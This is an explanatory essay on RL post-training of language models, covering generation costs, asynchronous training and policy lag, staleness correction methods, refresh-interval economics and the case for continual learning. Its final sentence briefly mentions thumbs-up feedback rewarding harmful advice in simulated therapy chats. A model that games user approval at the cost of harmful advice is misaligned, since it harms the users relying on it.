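Online sampling raises the number of operations by half, but it raises machine time much more because generation uses the hardware less efficiently than training. A training update can process all the tokens in a response together, whereas generation must produce them one at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and load the model's weights from memory again at every step. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed. If generation uses the hardware a tenth as efficiently as training,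 its $4PL$ operations take as long as $40PL$ training operations, and online DPO takes 3.75 times as long as offline DPO.

The calculation assumes the factor of ten, equal lengths and an equally large reward model. It leaves out the prompt and the extra compute that attention needs in long texts. If a simple program checks the answers instead of a reward model, the ratio falls to 3.5. If the policy writes eight responses and training uses only the best and the worst, generation takes 160 units and scoring 16, so the ratio rises to 12. A developer who goes through the same offline dataset several times can save the reference policy's probabilities after the first pass. Each later pass then takes 12 units, a fifth of what online DPO needs for new pairs.

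Offline DPO takes about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 pairs of 1,000-token responses. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in 53 minutes, but would need 3 hours and 20 minutes for online DPO. People judging the new pairs at two minutes each would need 333 hours. The machine time for new responses therefore matters most when the feedback is automatic, because people's time is likely to cost more than the processor's.

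### How much of the time goes on generation

In the table, generation accounts for 40 of the 60 units, or two thirds, and many measurements are close to this. *RollPacker* (2025) reports measurements for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO on responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Generation took about 70% of each training step, scoring 5% to 13%, and the update 21% to 23%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average generation share of 64% for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, and *SRT* (2026) reports 65% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over four training algorithms.

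The share of training time spent on generation depends on the set-up. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors (GPUs). A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of roughly 70% and 85%, and of over 90% when outputs are long. Much of this evidence comes from training models to reason at length, so the share may be lower for a chat model with short replies.

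Using more machines can also reduce generation's share of training time. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compared training methods on 64 GPUs with a 14-billion-parameter model. One was DAPO, the GRPO variant that the ReCode team also used. DAPO drops groups in which every answer earns the same reward and generates more to replace them, so it needed three times as many responses per step as GRPO, and its steps took 1.83 times as long. If generation time also tripled and nothing else changed, generation took about 42% of a GRPO step.

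Speeding up generation shortens only the part of a training step spent generating. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them together, which avoids some of the memory traffic. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this made generation 1.54 to 1.77 times as fast, with no visible effect on accuracy, but whole training steps only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. If generation takes 70% of a step, instant generation would make the step about 3.3 times as fast.

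### Training without waiting

Machines sit idle for some of the time spent on generation. *EfficientRollout* timed one batch of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Half finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. In synchronous training, the update can't start until the last response arrives, so most of the machines did little for three quarters of the generation time.

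Asynchronous training removes this wait by letting generation and updating run at once, usually on separate machines:

1. The generating machines hold a copy of the policy, say version 10, and write responses to a stream of prompts.
2. As each response is finished and scored, it joins a pool.
3. The training machines take a batch from the pool as soon as there are enough responses, and update the policy to version 11.
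4. They send the new weights to the generating machines, which carry on writing.

A response generated by version 10 of the policy may not reach the training machines until the policy is at version 14. Its policy lag is then four updates.

Suppose one group of machines takes 60 seconds to generate a batch and another takes 40 seconds to train on it. If the two groups take turns, each update takes 100 seconds, and one group is always idle. If they work at the same time, each update takes 60 seconds. The number of operations stays the same, so the time saved comes entirely from less waiting.

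Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, studied how far off-policy the data can be before performance drops. On an instruction-following task, they trained Llama 3.1 8B 40% faster than in a synchronous run, with the same final performance. Among the RLHF algorithms they tested, online DPO was the most robust to older responses, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. Attempts to save even more compute reduced performance.

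### Correcting for old responses

The standard correction for an old response is to weight it by its importance weight, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. These weights become extreme for long responses because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and if every token has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004.

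A few responses can then dominate the update. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 7.3. The formula for the statistical weight of discounted labels, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives 1.2, so the eight responses provide little more information than one. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts noisier updates. Its method lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, whenever the number falls. The paper reports stable training with responses up to 128 updates old.

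GRPO and PPO avoid products over whole responses by using a separate ratio for each token, and they clip these ratios to limit their effect. Li and colleagues used limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.1 under the old policy that generated it and has a probability of 0.3 now. Its ratio is 3, above the upper limit, so the token no longer affects the update. Truncation is milder because it caps the token's weight, for example at 2, but still lets the token affect the update. Both methods make updates less noisy but bias them.

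Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of limiting the ratios in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Training with a loss that truncates the ratios led to a much higher final success rate than training with DAPO's clipped loss. They also found that the ratios can be wrong even without any lag, because the machines that generate responses and the machines that train the model run different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same model weights. Computing the model's last layer more precisely on both sets of machines raised the estimated final success rate from 52% to 61%.

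Even exact importance weights do not fully correct for old data. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) tested this on a small task, recognising handwritten digits, where a network learned only from whether guesses were right. The guesses came from a copy of the network that was 1,000 updates old. Without correction, the network's error stayed at 90%, no better than chance. With exact importance weights, it fell to about 8% after 10,000 updates. A third method used no importance weights but gave little influence to failures that the current network would rarely repeat, and its error fell to 2%.

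Osband argues that an old policy makes many mistakes the new one has already learned to avoid, and further training on them adds mostly noise. A surprising success, however, can teach the new policy something. He tested the idea only on small, controlled tasks, not on full language-model training.

A developer can also discard old responses, but this wastes the computation used to generate them and can bias the data. Long responses take more time to generate, so they are older by the time they are used for training, and they often belong to harder problems. A strict age limit would therefore remove hard problems more often than easy ones.

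### How much lag does training tolerate?

Khatri and colleagues tested two ways of organising asynchronous training, using an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems whose answers a program could check. In each run, 64 GPUs only generated responses and the other 16 trained the policy. Each update used 16 responses to each of 48 prompts.

In the first arrangement, delayed PPO, the generating machines produce a large batch and the trainers divide it among up to eight updates, so the last update uses the oldest data. In the second, PipelineRL, the trainers send out new weights after every update, and the generating machines switch to them even mid-response. The trainers pause if they get more than a set number of updates ahead.

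PipelineRL reached a given success rate with less compute, mainly because machines spent less time idle. Khatri and colleagues say in one part of the paper that the final success rates were similar, but elsewhere they say PipelineRL also raised the final rate. They chose a maximum lag of eight updates as the best setting, although four did equally well.

Li and colleagues found that the same lag slowed learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and admitted only responses up to a set number of updates old. Over the first 400 updates, the model improved more slowly at higher limits, most clearly at a limit of eight. This is compatible with the findings of Khatri and colleagues, who compared runs by the computing they used. A run with more lag can improve less per update but more for the same amount of computing if its updates take less time.

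Li and colleagues divide the lag into updates that happen while the model is writing a response and updates that happen while the finished response waits in the pool. Suppose version 10 writes the first half of a response and version 12 writes the second half. The trainers are at version 12 when the response is finished, and they use it at version 17. The first half then lags by seven updates and the second by five, so the average lag is six updates, one from generation and five from waiting.

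Once the trainers have enough data, keeping extra responses waiting in the pool does not speed up training. Li and colleagues therefore proposed PACE (pool-aware control of effective staleness), which sets a target size for the pool and discards roughly the surplus. If 200 responses are waiting and the target is 150, it aims to reject a quarter of them, starting with those that have the highest staleness scores. The score counts waiting time in full but gives generation time less weight when the current policy assigns the early part of the response about the same probability as before. This makes a long answer to a hard problem less likely to be discarded just because it took a long time to generate.

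On six GPUs, an update took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training, 26.2 seconds with ordinary asynchronous training, and 28.2 seconds with PACE. The table shows each method's average accuracy on six maths tests at its best point in 300 updates. The second results column is for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model that could run code while solving a problem.

| Training | Maths without tools | Maths with code |
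|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE, ignoring waiting time in the ranking | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Asynchronous training was 3.7 times as fast per update, but without controlling the pool it lost 5 points in one setting and 16 in the other. PACE recovered the lost points and kept nearly all the speed. In the first setting, removing waiting time from the ranking eliminated the benefit.

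Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, tested much longer delays. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 8,000 updates and sent new weights to the copy of the model that generates responses only every 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 updates. With a delay of 128, a response could be up to 127 updates old.

Their own method, Gibbs-gap policy optimisation (GGPO), avoids importance weights by using the exact solution of the RLHF objective. For the best policy, the adjusted reward

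$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the same for every response to a prompt. If two responses have different adjusted rewards, the policy gives one of them too little probability, whoever wrote them. GGPO compares the adjusted rewards in a group and trains the policy to make them equal. AGRO, an earlier method, shares this aim but measures the differences by their variance.

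| Method | Accuracy, delay of 8 | Accuracy, delay of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| GRPO with truncated weights | – | 40.7% |
| AGRO | 45.1% | about 40.9% |
| GGPO | 46.6% | 46.4% |

The figures are averages over the problems in five maths benchmarks. GRPO's accuracy hardly changed up to a delay of 64, although Zhang and Zhang ran the delays between 8 and 128 only once each. GGPO's accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% throughout, but it depends on refreshing its reference policy, which moves to the latest version every 160 updates. With a fixed reference and a delay of 8, its accuracy was only 33.0%.

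Training tolerated long delays, but performance eventually declined when the data never changed. Zhang and Zhang also trained on a fixed pool of responses for 400 updates. GGPO's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 33.0% to 59.8% in 240 updates, then fell. AGRO and GRPO with truncated weights also peaked at 240 updates and declined as the policy moved further from the one that generated the responses.

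### Why a count of updates is not enough

Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online maths training also worked with responses up to 100 updates old, but their chat training became unstable at that interval. Such limits vary partly because updates differ in size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between renewals of the model copy that generates responses. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, training stayed stable while $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit. For example, if the highest safe learning rate is $10^{-6}$ with a renewal every 8 updates, it is about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ with a renewal every 64.

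This may help explain why a lag of eight caused more trouble for Li and colleagues than for Khatri and colleagues. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, twice that of Khatri and colleagues, so their policy could move about twice as far in eight updates. The two studies also used different starting models and batch sizes, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the learning rate.

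A lower learning rate can also hide the problem. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. If a run fails after 1,000 updates, halving its learning rate may make it stable, or it may just postpone the failure to about update 2,000. A developer who saw rewards rise over the first 1,500 updates could not tell which had happened. A lower rate also slows learning, which offsets some of the time saved by asynchronous training.

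### Old responses are not old preferences

All these experiments used a fixed standard to judge responses. The maths studies used a program that compares answers with known solutions, which don't change during training. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a fixed reward model. The results therefore show how well training works with old responses, but not how well it works with old preferences or outdated software.

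At 28 seconds per update, a lag of eight updates is less than four minutes, and a lag of 128 is about an hour. The share of "both are bad" votes in Chatbot Arena rose by only about 0.002 percentage points an hour. If preferences change at anything like that speed, the delay inside an asynchronous system makes no practical difference to how current the preference data is.

The training algorithm determines how much policy lag is acceptable, which developers count in updates, but how old feedback can be depends on the outside world and is more naturally measured in days or months.

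### How often to refresh

The best time to renew the feedback depends on what a refresh costs and how quickly an outdated model loses value. Suppose one refresh costs $F = \$20{,}000$, including labels, training, tests and release. Suppose also that each day of age adds $d = \$500$ to the daily loss, through cancelled subscriptions, for example. A ten-day-old model then loses \$5,000 a day compared with a fresh one. If the developer refreshes every $T$ days, the model is $T/2$ days old on average, and the total cost per day is

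$$C(T) = \frac{F}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

Frequent refreshes make the first term large and rare ones make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2F}{d}} = \sqrt{80} \approx 9 \text{ days}$$

| Days between refreshes | Cost of refreshing, per day | Loss from age, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$20,000 | \$250 | \$20,250 |
| 7 | \$2,857 | \$1,750 | \$4,607 |
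| 9 | \$2,222 | \$2,250 | \$4,472 |
| 14 | \$1,429 | \$3,500 | \$4,929 |
| 30 | \$667 | \$7,500 | \$8,167 |
| 90 | \$222 | \$22,500 | \$22,722 |

Daily and quarterly refreshes both cost about five times as much as the best interval. Small departures from the best interval matter little, and refreshing every two weeks costs only 10% more. Because of the square root, misjudging how fast the loss grows also has a limited effect. A developer who thinks the loss grows four times as fast as it does would refresh every four and a half days, which costs 25% more than necessary.

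The best refresh interval depends on the dollar amounts, which are invented. If each day of age added only \$5 to the daily loss, the best interval would be 89 days, and a quarterly refresh would be almost exactly right. The formula also assumes that the loss keeps growing at the same rate. In practice, it would probably level off once performance on the affected tasks had fallen as far as it could, which would make the quarterly refresh less costly than the table suggests.

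A slow release process raises the total cost at any interval. A week between feedback and release adds \$3,500 a day, nearly as much as the total cost at the best interval.

When changes are sudden, refreshing the model after a test detects one can cost less than refreshing on a regular schedule. Suppose that a library removes an important function once every 100 days on average, and that each removal costs \$50,000 a day until the next refresh. With regular refreshes, the average cost per day is the same as in the table, because each removal goes uncorrected for an average of $T/2$ days. If a daily test detects the removal and the developer refreshes the model within a day, each removal costs \$70,000 including the refresh. That averages \$700 a day, compared with \$4,472 for the best regular schedule. The test must be accurate, because one false alarm every ten days would add \$2,000 a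 day. Testing also works better for software than for tastes, which may never change enough in one day to set off an alarm.

### The case for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should keep learning instead of being retrained periodically. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance falls below a level they consider acceptable. The decline then starts again, so performance follows a sawtooth over time. The second term of the formula above is the average loss from these declines.

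Their argument concerns what they call measurable deployment, where a system still receives a usable reward after release but cannot reach the best possible policy because the world is too complex for its size or training time. They start from Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. A program that has solved draughts can stop because more experience would not improve its play, but a coding assistant must keep learning because no version of it is the best for every project and library it will encounter.

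Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the world keeps changing after a system's release. The system's own actions can change it, as when recommendations alter what people like. Outside conditions change, for example with the seasons or as machines wear out. The goals can change when a company or a regulator sets new priorities. And situations arise that the training data didn't cover, however much data there was.

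Their main examples are Cursor's Tab model and Lyft, which matches drivers with passengers. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that updated its estimates from the results of its own matches. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft tested the system by switching repeatedly between the old and new policies before releasing it everywhere. It reported over \$30 million in extra revenue a year.

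Behdin and colleagues point out that Cursor needs new data after each update partly because of its training algorithm, and would need it even if programmers' habits stayed the same. Its two-hour cycle is therefore weaker evidence of rapid change in the world than it appears.

They also address the objection that periodic retraining is already a way of adapting. They agree that it is, but say the difference is whether people outside the system or the system itself decides when to update. The example of the removed library function supports their view that good timing is valuable, but the model doesn't have to choose the moment, since an ordinary test written by developers can trigger the refresh.

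Behdin and colleagues start from a definition that ranks agents by performance and leaves out the cost of each update. With the same \$500 growth in the daily loss, a two-hour interval is best in the formula only if a refresh costs less than \$2. A refresh can be that cheap when feedback arrives free with every request and the tests run automatically, but not when it needs thousands of paid judgements. Behdin and colleagues are more cautious in their advice than in their general claim, since they tell developers to ask whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient before investing in continual learning.

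On safety, they respond to the argument that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. They say a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case learning goes wrong. This is a convincing case against a model that nobody updates, but a less convincing one against a model that developers retrain every week or two and test each time, because that model has little time to become outdated and users never get an untested version.

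Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems with a reward that developers can trust. Completed rides come close to what Lyft wants. Thumbs-up votes arrive just as quickly and cost nothing to collect, but they can reward harmful advice, as they did in Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chats.
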